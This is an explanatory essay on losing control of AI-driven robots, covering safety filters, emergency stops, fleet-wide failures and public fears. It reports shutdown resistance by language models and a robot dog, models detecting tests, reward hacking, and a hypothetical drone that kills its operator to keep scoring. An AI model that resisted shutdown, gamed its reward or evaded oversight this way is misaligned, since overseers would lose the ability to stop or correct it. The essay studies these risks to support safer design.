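The first premise is hardly in dispute. Robots have fetched ketchup when asked for milk, and opened the wrong drawer because the training reward favoured it. Most such divergences are harmless. Loss of control doesn't strictly require divergence, because an AI system that escaped human control could be following its plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that somebody could deliberately build or instruct a system to do this.

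### Noticing in time

How much time people have to intervene depends on the harm. If a supervisor needs one second to see a problem and press a button, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre in that time. A supervisor who checks 50 robots on a screen, for two seconds each, sees each one only once every 100 seconds.

Slower harms leave more time to intervene, but people may have no reason to check for them. When a robot puts a medicine bottle within a baby's reach, it moves smoothly and reports that the task is done. Chin and colleagues list several ways in which the sensing part of control can fail, including distorted information, too little detail, and indicators that change only after the damage is done. A company that tracks how many tasks its robots finish would count this task as a success.

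Software can monitor a robot more closely than a person can, but it must check each command before the next one arrives. If a robot receives 50 commands a second, the software has 20 milliseconds for each check. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of AI in physical machines, write that monitoring methods must become much more efficient before they can work at that speed.

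Engineers would rather find the problem before the robot is sold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that language models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which can make test results misleading. Alt and colleagues predict the same for advanced robot models, because a simulated kitchen looks different from a real one. Their prediction is more plausible for a robot that uses a language model as its planner than for a policy that only maps images to movements.

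So the second premise will often be true, especially for harms that happen in a second or that look like good work. This is a reason to want protection that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the harm.

### Limits that do not trust the policy

Barez argues that robots need safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. The idea is older than learning robots. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, describe how protections against broken parts came first, then limits on contact between people and robots, and finally attempts to make the robot's own decisions safe. They stress that the newer protections don't replace the older ones.

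The simplest protection is to make the robot weak or slow. The energy of a moving arm is

E = ½ × m × v²

where m is the mass in motion and v is its speed. For 4 kilograms at 1 metre per second, that is 2 joules. At 0.2 metres per second it is 0.08 joules, or 25 times less. Engineers can set such limits in the motor controller, where the policy has no say. An international specification for robots that work beside people gives limits for the force, pressure and energy that human bodies can tolerate.

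An emergency stop halts the machine when someone presses a button. An interlock halts it automatically, for example when someone opens the gate of a robot's cage. Both work without any information about the robot's goal.

A safety filter is subtler, because it lets the robot keep working. It sits between the policy and the motors and changes only those commands that would break a rule. Here is a simple rule for keeping an arm at least half a metre from a person:

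maximum approach speed = 2 × (distance − 0.5)

The distance is in metres, the speed is in metres per second, and the 2 means "2 per second". Suppose the policy keeps asking the arm to approach at 0.8 metres per second:

| Distance to the person | Fastest approach allowed | What the motors do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 3.0 m/s | Approach at 0.8 m/s, as requested |
| 1 m | 1.0 m/s | Approach at 0.8 m/s, as requested |
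| 0.6 m | 0.2 m/s | Approach at 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Stop approaching |
| 0.4 m | −0.2 m/s | Back away at 0.2 m/s |

If the arm starts 1 metre away and always approaches as fast as the rule allows, the distance after t seconds is

distance = 0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−2t)

After one second the distance is about 0.57 metres, and after two seconds about 0.51. The arm keeps getting closer but never gets as close as 0.5 metres. The quantity (distance − 0.5) is a control barrier function, which Perlo and colleagues list among the established tools for formally verifying how a robot will behave.

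The filter holds the arm back in the same way whether the problem is a fault, a reward hack or a wrongly learned goal. It would also hold back a robot that was resisting correction, as long as the robot couldn't alter the filter.

The guarantee holds only if the motors can brake fast enough. To follow the rule exactly, an arm moving at 1 metre per second must brake at 2 metres per second per second, and an arm moving at 5 metres per second must brake at 10, so designers also need to cap the top speed. The guarantee can also fail when people move. If someone 0.6 metres away walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the rule requires the robot to retreat at 0.8 metres per second, which it can't do if the fridge is right behind it.

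### What the filter cannot do

A filter can only use the distance it measures. If a person is 0.6 metres away but the sensor reports 1 metre, the filter allows 1.0 metre per second, five times the proper limit. If the sensor misses the person, the filter has no distance to put into its formula. Feng and colleagues describe how an attacker with a laser can hide a real obstacle from a robot's distance sensor or create one that isn't there. They add that an unlucky reflection can cause the same kind of error. Giving the filter a separate sensor helps, because that sensor is less likely to fail at the same moment as the robot's main camera.

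Many harms have little to do with distance. A robot can pour boiling water on a hand, or leave a gas ring on and roll out of the room without hitting anything. Alt and colleagues describe a robot that hands a knife to a toddler and an automated laboratory that releases a hazardous compound. They complain that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. Engineers can add more rules, such as never pouring hot liquid with a hand below the spout, but the safety filter then has to recognise a hand, a spout and hot water. As it covers more kinds of harm, it relies more on the kind of learned judgement it was meant to avoid.

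Some useful jobs also require contact with people. A robot that never came within half a metre of anyone could not help an old man out of bed. A robot doing that job would need limits on force instead, which are harder to choose because lifting him takes enough strength to injure him.

Then there is the question of what "stop" means. A factory arm can lock its brakes and stay where it is. A humanoid stands up only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls if someone cuts the power. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases

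60 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules

This is over 200 times the energy of the moving arm described earlier, and a child may be standing underneath. A better emergency stop would make the robot crouch or sit before switching off its motors. But crouching takes balance, so if the learned balancing policy has gone wrong, the emergency stop would depend on the same policy it was meant to stop. A simpler backup controller might manage the crouch on a flat floor, but probably not halfway down a staircase.

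The third premise is therefore false for a slow, bench-mounted arm with a working emergency stop, and sometimes true for a humanoid among people. In both cases the robot does nothing to prevent people from stopping it, and the premise would be much more worrying if it did.

### Would a robot resist being switched off?

The usual argument that it would doesn't require a fear of death. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets it out before criticising it:

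1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps itself running.
2. So agents with such goals are likely to try to keep themselves running.
3. So they are likely to avoid being shut down.

A sufficiently capable cup robot with 20 cups left to clear would clear 20 if it stayed on and none if somebody switched it off. The same goes for a robot that waters plants or guards a warehouse, which is why the argument seems to apply to almost any goal. (Whether an agent would also protect its goal from revision is a separate dispute.)

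Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a robot dog run by a language model prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

Thorstad is mainly interested in whether such arguments support fears of an existential catastrophe, and he thinks they fall well short. One gap is that an agent can have several goals. Staying on may help with the cups but conflict with a goal of respecting what people want. Suppose the robot gets 1 point per cup and loses 50 points for ignoring an order to shut down. With 20 cups left, resisting is worth

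20 − 50 = −30

so it switches itself off. The argument therefore needs a further assumption about what the agent's goals are and how much each one counts. This is right, but the example also shows the limits of the reassurance. With 100 cups left, resisting is worth 100 − 50 = +50, and the robot stays on. A fixed penalty for disobedience works only until something bigger is at stake.

Another gap is that a robot may resist shutdown for reasons other than continuing something catastrophic. A catastrophe would make many goals much harder to achieve. A robot that clears teacups, for example, would soon have none to clear if nobody were left to drink tea.

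Thorstad also examines two mathematical results. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will reliably try to stop people from pressing its off button, while one that prefers the outcome of being off will try to get the button pressed. Thorstad answers that the proof leaves out the shutdown request itself, which is evidence that something is wrong. A robot that cares about the consequences should take that evidence into account.

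This can be put in numbers. Say that staying on is normally worth 20 points, but costs 1,000 if the robot is about to cause a disaster it hasn't noticed. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, staying on is worth about 19 points. If an urgent request raises the chance to one in ten, it is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −82

and the robot should switch itself off. The calculation works only if the robot's own goals count the disaster as a loss. For a robot that scores nothing but cups, a flooded kitchen costs zero.

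The other result, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those goals favour carrying on. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, because someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not wonder whether stealing an albino one is allowed, and leading AI models also apply what they have learned to new cases. This objection seems fair for language models. But a robot that keeps fetching the ketchup has applied the wrong lesson, so its makers shouldn't be too confident that it has learned what "stop" means in general.

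### Is it just confusion?

Most of the evidence on resistance to shutdown comes from language models without bodies. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that a shutdown was coming. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials.

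Thorstad isn't surprised, since the models had instructions to finish the problems and no reason to think that the shutdown mattered more. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad also mentions a follow-up in which researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to comply, and the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that the shutdown was to replace the model with a more capable system, although a model trying to preserve itself should have resisted that most.

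He adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the original task, that it was only one task, and that one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions. So these models probably resisted because their instructions conflicted, not because they had a general drive to survive.

The best reply is that an off switch has to work even when the instructions are bad. A man with his sleeve caught in a gripper will shout "stop!" without explaining how the robot should comply or which instruction takes priority. If the robot treats his shout as an interruption to its task and carries on, he is still in danger, even if it only misunderstood its instructions.

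The results also depend on where the instruction appears. The abstract of *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which reports more than 100,000 trials, says that models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A robot maker would naturally put such a rule there. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. This is hard to reconcile with the fall to 2% unless details such as placement matter a great deal.

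This reply is a good argument against relying on a robot's obedience. It is much weaker evidence that robots would fight to continue a catastrophe, and Thorstad's objections stand on that point. The models in these experiments are also no longer the newest, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how a robot bought today would behave.

Researchers have tried to train agents to be neutral about how long they keep running. Thorstad describes one method that rewards agents for doing well in whatever time they have, while leaving the length of that time to chance. In a small simulated world, such agents could press a button to delay their shutdown and collect more coins, but they pressed it only some of the time. This made them less useful, a loss Thorstad calls a high "safety tax". A cup robot trained this way might leave recharging its battery to chance.

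A switch that directly cuts motor power reduces performance much less. It also works whether the robot is confused or resisting, provided that the robot can't interfere with it. Stix and colleagues recommend giving any AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, and clearing tables doesn't require access to the shutdown software. Restricting access is harder when the system has a body. Alt and colleagues warn that robots with physical access to their own hardware might be able to remove their safeguards. The cup robot's policy was trained by imitation, probably on examples that never showed its own switch being used, and nothing in that training rewarded protecting the switch. The risk of interference is greater for a robot that has capable hands and a planner that can reason about what the switch does.

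### From one robot to many

A single robot that nobody can stop endangers the people near it until its battery runs out. For the harm to become a catastrophe, it would have to multiply, and the most obvious way that could happen is through a model shared by many robots.

Suppose 1,000 robots each fail dangerously on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, there will be about one a day, and the chance of ten or more on any given day is less than one in a million. If all the robots run the same model and fail for the same reason, there may be no failures for years and then 1,000 in one day. The average is the same in both cases, but a city's ambulances can cope with one failure a day and not with 1,000 at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI agents built on the same model may fail together, though it adds that evidence from deployed systems is limited.

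A bad update can spread quickly through a fleet of robots, and stopping them can be slow. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down or reconfiguring robots may require visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would make this faster, but it would also give attackers a way in and raise serious privacy concerns. Robots can also make things worse for each other. Perlo and colleagues imagine a swarm that gets physically stuck and runs people over while trying to free itself.

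Designers can use a distance filter to stop a cup robot from hitting people because its task never requires hitting anyone. That protection doesn't work for an armed robot, which is meant to hurt people. Its safety depends on whether it selects the right targets, which no simple formula can check. Perlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI-controlled drones had already been used with lethal intent, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat.

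Armed robots could also be dangerous while working exactly as intended. Alt and colleagues argue that they would make coups easier, because a coup now needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, any of whom may refuse. With enough automation, it might need only a few people at the top. Somebody would still control the robots, so this isn't loss of control under the international definition. But Chin and colleagues would say that control is always relative to someone, and that everyone except those few people would have lost it.

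People may be unable to stop a robot safely if a critical service depends on it. Suppose a country's hospitals rely on robots to move medicines, and the robots start delivering one dose in 5,000 to the wrong ward. Everyone knows about the fault and every off switch works. But if the hospitals no longer have enough porters, switching the robots off might kill more patients than leaving them on. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Dependence on robots, even ones that don't resist being switched off, may be the most realistic way to meet the "extremely costly" part of the international definition.

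### Catastrophe or ordinary accidents?

People who see a path to catastrophe don't need to believe that today's cup robot will rebel. Their case is that each step towards dependence on robots makes sense to whoever takes it. Alt and colleagues describe how it might go. Companies redesign workplaces around machines, as they already have in warehouses and ports, and people gradually lose the skills to run things without them. Competition between countries encourages everyone to deploy robots before they are safe. Eventually robots build and maintain other robots. If their number doubled every year, one million would become a billion in ten years:

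1,000,000 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000,000,000

By then, an error in a widely shared model could affect most of the physical economy, and the people who wanted to correct it would depend on the same machines for food and electricity. Stix and colleagues add that solving the problem of AI goals would not be enough, because a malfunction could also set off a disaster in a society this vulnerable. They think it highly likely that society would eventually face such a threat.

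Those who expect ordinary accidents rather than a loss of control argue that a runaway robot would be harder to sustain than a runaway program. A program can copy itself in seconds, but a robot needs motors, batteries, chips and spare parts, which come from mines and factories full of people. A robot is also easy to find. Each accident leaves evidence, such as injuries, videos and lawsuits, and gives engineers a chance to fix the cause before robots become more powerful, as Cruise did after its San Francisco accident. On this view, robots will be like cars, which have killed many people but pose no risk of taking control. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise expect that AI will never have the abilities needed to escape human control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

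The same document names three conditions for a severe loss of control: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they can do so. In February 2026 it judged that current systems fell short, partly because agents failed at long tasks. It also noted that the length of task they could handle had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would be about 2.7 times as long after ten months, so that part of the judgement was bound to become outdated quickly. The comparison with cars is also weaker than it looks, because many small accidents with different causes don't prepare anyone for a single shared failure.

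The robots now at work are much more likely to cause ordinary accidents than a catastrophic loss of control. They still need people to supply, repair and often rescue them, and no known incident comes close to meeting all four premises on a large scale. The catastrophic case depends on things that haven't happened yet, above all robots that can build more robots and services that can't run without them. People can at least measure dependence as it grows. A hospital, for example, could switch off every robot on a quiet day to see how long it can manage, while it still has enough porters to call back in.

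## What people fear about autonomous robots

Employees who have worked with robots worry more about their jobs than about losing control of the machines. In an online survey, 391 of them, mostly in the UK and the US, described their fears in their own words. They mentioned lost or changed jobs 165 times, unreliable robots 94 times, robots taking over 31 times, and war and weapons 5 times.

These counts are rough. The survey asked "What kinds of fears do you have about working with physical robots", which implies that people have some, although 65 answered that they had none. The takeover category also covered very different answers. One person feared that robots would "become autonomous and turn against humans", while others meant that robots would take over people's roles at work.

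People have different worries about robots in the home. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, asked 163 German students for their good and bad thoughts about living with VIVA, a child-sized social robot on wheels. Of the 576 bad thoughts, 143 were about privacy and data security. Another 81 were from students who feared losing their own autonomy, for example by coming to depend on the robot. Only 22 were about threats such as the "danger of becoming autonomous".

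So "fear of robots" covers at least six fears, which the cup robot could provoke in different ways:

- Injury: the arm hits somebody.
- Unreliability: the robot drops mugs, and its owner spends the evening supervising it.
- Loss of human authority: the robot's choices stand, because nobody can overrule it or nobody bothers to.
- Takeover: robots in general stop answering to people.
- Lost work: the café downstairs buys a cup robot and dismisses a waiter.
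- Threat to identity: people feel less special once a machine can do what they do, or looks as they do.

Some of these fears conflict. A robot that needs constant supervision is unlikely to replace the waiter. He loses his job if the robot does exactly what its designers planned, so making robots follow their plans more closely would make the fear of job loss more realistic.

### The rebellion story

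Stories about creations that turn on their makers are older than robots. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature and abandons it in horror, and the feud that follows ends in Victor's death. The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, in which artificial workers rise up and kill almost everyone.

Isaac Asimov, who wrote many stories about robots from 1939 onwards, called the public's suspicion of them the "Frankenstein complex". His fictional robots obey Three Laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people. The public in his stories still distrusts the robots, and the manufacturers try to reassure people, sometimes by hiding the truth.

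One of these stories, "Little Lost Robot", is closer to the real mechanisms than most films are. An irritated engineer tells a robot to get lost, and it obeys this bad instruction literally by hiding among dozens of identical robots. The obedience becomes dangerous because the manufacturer has quietly weakened the robot's First Law.

Psychologists often blame fiction for people's fears of robots. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) argues that most people have never met a real robot, so films and news largely shape their beliefs. This is plausible, but stories about rebellion may also have lasted because people already had a sensible worry about making something capable and then failing to control it. Wiener, who knew how the machines worked, used "The Monkey's Paw" to explain that worry.

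The rebellion story misleads people about motive. Čapek's robots come to hate their masters, but a robot that fetches ketchup instead of milk has no such hatred, so anyone watching for signs of resentment would miss the fault.

### Does autonomy make robots frightening?

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck ran the best-known experiment on this question in *Can we control it?* (2017). They showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks, telling one group that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the other that the robots could only follow commands. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), a survey of research on robot security, reports that the sample was 176 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

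Everyone then answered questions about robots in general, including how much they saw them as a realistic threat (to jobs, resources and safety) and an identity threat (to what makes humans distinctive). People who had watched the supposedly autonomous robots reported more of both kinds of threat, had a more negative attitude towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

The researchers concluded that the feeling of threat explained the opposition, with realistic threats often mattering more. This kind of analysis multiplies two numbers:

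indirect effect = a × b

Here a is how much the video raised the feeling of threat, and b is how much opposition rises with each extra point of threat. The researchers controlled a by deciding at random who watched which video, but they did not control b. Feeling threatened may lead people to oppose research, or people who already oppose it may be quicker to report a threat.

A bigger limitation is that the "autonomous" video combined acting without supervision with disregarding a command. A robot that clears the table unsupervised is autonomous, and so is one that keeps clearing after its owner says "stop", but only the second disregards a command. We can't tell from the experiment which of these alarmed people.

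*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough later tests. Four experiments described an imaginary AI assistant called Corion to a total of 2,702 Americans, and three of the experiments varied its autonomy. In the autonomous version, Corion turns itself on when a breeze cools the room, stops doing maths and decides to read about wind instead. This is close to autonomy in the philosophical sense, since Corion chooses its own goals.

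In the first experiment, the description raised Corion's perceived autonomy from 12 to 75 on a scale of 0 to 100. The belief that AI may harm people rose by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. Researchers often express such a result as

d = (difference between the two averages) ÷ (typical spread of answers within a group)

which came to 0.28. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would be the more worried of the two about 58% of the time. With no effect at all it would be 50%. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, autonomy accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm.

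None of the three experiments found that autonomy increased support for banning advanced AI. Złotowski and colleagues had found that autonomy increased opposition to research, so the results agree only in part. The difference may be because Corion is an assistant that does sums, and because a ban is a stronger measure than withdrawing support for research. Autonomy seems to have a real but small effect on fear.

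### Autonomous in which sense?

Other experiments have found no effect or the opposite one. Stapels and Eyssel gave students one of two descriptions of the robot VIVA. In one, it moved around and recharged on command. In the other, it did these things at its own discretion and suggested playing music when its owner came home. Students liked the autonomous version more (5.18 against 4.76 out of 7) and trusted it no less. But they rated it as only slightly more autonomous than the other version (4.55 against 4.18), so this is weak evidence that autonomy doesn't make people like or trust a robot less. Only about a quarter of the students wanted to live with VIVA in either form.

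*Synchrony, Affect, and Perceived Autonomy in Virtual Robot-Facilitated Anxiety Support Groups* (2026) reports on people who attended support sessions led by a robot. Those who thought a person was operating the robot felt more anxious afterwards than those who thought it was autonomous, even after accounting for their anxiety beforehand. They may have worried that a hidden operator was listening to the conversation, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

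In *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust*, Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues (2026) had people play an online game in which they told a robot which box to collect for points. Some robots could disobey. People generally trusted a robot more when it disobeyed to get them a better result than when its disobedience made no difference to the result. The exception was a robot that disobeyed to prevent losses but did so unreliably.

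These experiments used the word "autonomous" for quite different things:

| Experiment | What the autonomous machine could do | How people reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Złotowski and colleagues | Disregard human commands | Felt more threatened and opposed research more |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Turn itself on and change its own goals | Expected slightly more harm, but did not want more bans |
| Stapels and Eyssel | Move, recharge and make suggestions without a command | Liked it more and trusted it no less |
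| Woźniak and colleagues | Disobey in order to win the player more points | Trusted it more than a robot whose disobedience gained nothing |

People seem fairly relaxed about a robot that works without a human operator. They become uneasy when it might disobey them, though less so if they benefit. This is reasonable, and most people would feel the same about a guide dog's disobedience.

In the box game, however, people's ratings of how cooperative the helpful robot was fell into two clusters, which the average doesn't show. Some players apparently saw the robot as a good teammate, while others thought it had ignored them. A company that built a cup robot to disobey helpfully could please most of its customers and still alarm many of them.

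### Feeling less special

A robot's appearance also affects how willing people are to use it. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent* (2025), a review of research on unsettlingly human-like machines, describes an experiment in which 369 people watched videos of café robots. The robots looked like machines, humanoids or near-perfect copies of people, and worked either under supervision or fully autonomously. People were least willing to use the lifelike robots, especially the autonomous ones. A sense of threat to human identity helped to explain their reluctance.

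Yogeeswaran and colleagues tested whether ability matters too. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary that included an interview with either NAO, a small plastic humanoid, or Geminoid HI-2, an android with skin, hair and clothes, built to look like the engineer who made it. Some viewers heard that the new robots could outperform people at things like weightlifting, tennis and chess, while others heard only that the robots could do these things.

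Viewers who had heard that the robots outperformed people found the android more threatening than the humanoid. Among the other viewers, there was no significant difference. A robot apparently needs both a lifelike appearance and superior ability to seem like much of a rival.

A psychology paper called *I, Robot* attributes the effect of appearance to a wish to keep people and machines distinct. In three small studies, students rated pictures of robots. The more human the robots looked, the more the students wondered how robots differed from humans, and the more damage they expected the robots to do to people and their identity. Most of the students were women of about 19, and they rated photographs, so the studies are weak evidence of how a 50-year-old warehouse worker feels about a robot working nearby. In the survey of employees who had worked with robots, only a few complained that robots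 were too human-like.

People can feel that robots threaten human distinctiveness and still like them. In an experiment from *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), videos persuaded some people that robots could have conscious minds. These people then saw robots as a greater threat to human distinctiveness, but not to safety or jobs, and expected to be more comfortable in a shop or restaurant staffed by robots. A questionnaire that added all these threats into one "fear of robots" score would not have shown that only one of them had increased.

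Identity threat is the hardest of the six fears to call right or wrong, because engineers can measure how often a robot arm hits someone but not whether a chess player should feel diminished.

### What the polls ask

Polls about AI in general are a poor guide to what people think of robots. In October 2026, AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of US adults held that view. In a Quinnipiac poll a month earlier, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Respondents may have been picturing a chatbot, a fake video or a computer virus, none of which can physically strike anyone.

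Survey wording often makes it impossible to separate fear of robots from fear of AI. For example, Pauketat and colleagues asked people to rate the statement "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". Someone who fears chatbots but not robot vacuum cleaners cannot answer accurately.

The longest series about robots comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey. The share of people with a very or fairly positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014. It was 61% in 2017, but by then the question was about "robots and artificial intelligence", so the last part of the decline may not reflect a change in views of robots. A Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025 again found that more than 60% had a positive view, this time of robots and AI at work. That question is narrower, so the similar figures are not evidence that opinion stayed the same.

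How people feel about robots also depends on the job they imagine the robot doing. In the 2012 survey, Europeans mostly liked robots, but 60% favoured banning them from the care of children, the elderly and the disabled. These answers are consistent, because someone can be happy for a robot to weld cars and still not want one to bathe an elderly parent.

Comparisons between countries don't fit the usual stereotypes. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite studies in which Japanese people disliked androids more than Americans or Australians did, despite Japan's reputation for loving robots. They also cite one study that found more negative attitudes to robots in China than in the United States, and another that found few differences between Americans and Japanese. All of this research is more than ten years old, from before humanoids became common in Chinese shopping centres.

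### Why a jerk looks like a decision

People see intentions in almost anything that moves. *Seeing the mind of robots* (Kuster and Swiderska, 2020) mentions a classic 1944 demonstration in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes. Nearly every viewer described the shapes as characters who chased, bullied or protected each other. A humanoid robot has arms, legs and a head, so it needs to do much less to seem to have intentions.

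An experiment with a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors gives a more precise idea of what triggers this. In 2010, Elaine Short and colleagues had people play against a humanoid robot called Nico. It played fairly with one group. With a second group, it sometimes lost a round and announced that it had won. With a third, it looked at the player's hand and then changed its own to the winning gesture.

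Players attributed more of a mind to the robot when it cheated. They tended to see the false announcements as a malfunction, but the changed gesture as deliberate cheating. A false announcement could simply mean that the camera had misread someone's hand, but it is harder to think of a fault that would change scissors to rock at just the right moment.

The players' reasoning was sensible. Suppose a faulty hand switches at random to one of the two other gestures. Whenever it had been losing or drawing, it has a one in two chance of ending up with the winning gesture. The chance that three such switches all produce a win is

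½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

so after three of them, a player has some reason to doubt that the changes are random. But the players could still be wrong about whose intention they had detected. Short and colleagues had programmed Nico to cheat, so it was following its designers' plan exactly.

The same reasoning misleads people who watch videos of robots, because people tend not to share videos of a robot kicking the air. When the robot in Shaoxing kicked away its operator's remote control, the target looked too well chosen to be an accident. But if robots make 10,000 stray kicks and one in 1,000 happens to hit something meaningful, there will be about ten alarming videos, and viewers won't see the other 9,990 kicks. To judge whether a kick was aimed, viewers need to know how many others missed.

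People can also see a robot as hostile without crediting it with a rich mind. In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Kuester showed people short animations of robots that were either harmful or kind. People consistently attributed less of a mind to the harmful ones. The researchers compare this to how people dehumanise each other. Someone who watches a humanoid knock over a pensioner may therefore think of it as both vicious and mindless, and overlook the possibility that it lost its balance.

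### The drone that killed nobody

In May 2023, US Air Force colonel Tucker Hamilton told a conference in London about a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone attacked its operator. He said the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but it killed the operator because the operator had the final decision on each strike and sometimes said no. After its trainers took away points for that, he said, the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator was using to stop it from striking.

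Many news outlets reported this as a simulation the Air Force had run. The Air Force denied running it, and Hamilton then explained that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment", he said, adding that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

The logic is that of reward hacking. With invented numbers, suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each and the operator forbids three of the strikes:

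| What the drone does | Points before the repair | Points after a 1,000-point penalty for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator and destroys every site | 100 | −900 |
| Destroys the tower and then every site | 100 | 100 |

The penalty stops one bad behaviour and leaves another with the same advantage, as the kitchen bonus did with the cup robot.

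But the story depends on further assumptions that the retellings mostly left out. The simulation has to include the operator and the tower as things that a missile can hit. During training, the drone has to attack them often enough for the extra points to change its policy. Most importantly, silence has to count as permission. If the drone could fire only after receiving a "yes", killing the operator would prevent any further strikes, and so any further points. An engineer could improve the design simply by requiring a "yes" for every strike and building the weapon so that it cannot fire without one.

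People who shared the story as news were wrong about the event, but people who dismissed it after the correction were also wrong if they concluded that nothing like it could happen. The story is evidence of how a badly designed reward could fail, but not of how often such rewards exist or whether any armed drone has one.

### Trusting a robot too much

Fear is only one way of misjudging a robot. People can also trust it more than its performance justifies, which researchers call overtrust.

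Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged an emergency to test this in 2016. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it went into the wrong room on the way. While the participant was inside the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. The participant opened the door and found the same robot pointing towards an unfamiliar exit, although they could have left the way they had come in.

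All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

The participants may have guessed that a university would not put them in real danger. They may also have assumed that a robot built for emergencies would be better at finding exits than meeting rooms. Both assumptions were reasonable, and people in a real fire would probably make the second one too. The researchers had expected the robot's mistakes to put people off, and were surprised that they didn't.

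People can also be reluctant to switch a robot off. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* describes an experiment in which a small robot pleaded "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of the dark. The researchers had scripted the plea, which made the robot seem to have a will of its own. In a similar experiment, the experimenter told 106 people to turn a robot off, but the robot asked them to leave it on, and a third of them did as the robot asked.

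A robot can therefore stay on without blocking its off switch, because the person may hesitate to press it. The debate about whether machines would resist shutdown mostly concerns what the machine would do, not this hesitation. If a cup robot's makers gave it a sad voice to improve sales, they would unintentionally make it a little harder to stop in an emergency.

Fear does not reliably keep people from trusting robots too much, because people often fear one thing and overtrust robots with another. In the VIVA experiment, students who listed more bad points trusted the robot's competence less, but did not rate its goodwill significantly lower. Someone may worry about a robot uprising in 2050 and still let a robot carry boiling soup past a toddler this evening. It would be safer to worry somewhat less about an uprising and much more about immediate physical risks.

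### Which fears have a mechanism behind them?

The most common fear in the employee survey was losing work, which can happen even if robots never depart from their original plan. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each additional industrial robot per thousand US workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points between 1990 and 2007. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots destroyed manufacturing jobs but that new service jobs made up for them. These are averages, and the new jobs may be little comfort to a 55-year-old welder if they go to other people. The findings also come from a period when robots were programmed arms behind fences, so they can't show how robots with learned policies will affect cleaners or waiters. Some workers may welcome the change, and *Affective Attitudes Toward Robots at Work* points out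 that technology can be a relief from an unsatisfying job.

For the other fears, people are often right about the outcome but wrong about the cause. A parent who keeps a child away from a kicking humanoid because it might turn evil is taking a sensible precaution for a poor reason. The mistaken reason matters because a parent who watches for evil may miss other dangers, such as a friendly-looking robot that puts a medicine bottle beside the cot.

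| Fear | Mechanism that could produce it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | A fault, a mistaken command, or a planned movement with somebody in the way | Strong. Robots have injured people, though it is often unclear whether learning played any part |
| Unreliability | Distribution shift, learned shortcuts, and small errors that add up | Strong, both in simulation and on physical robots |
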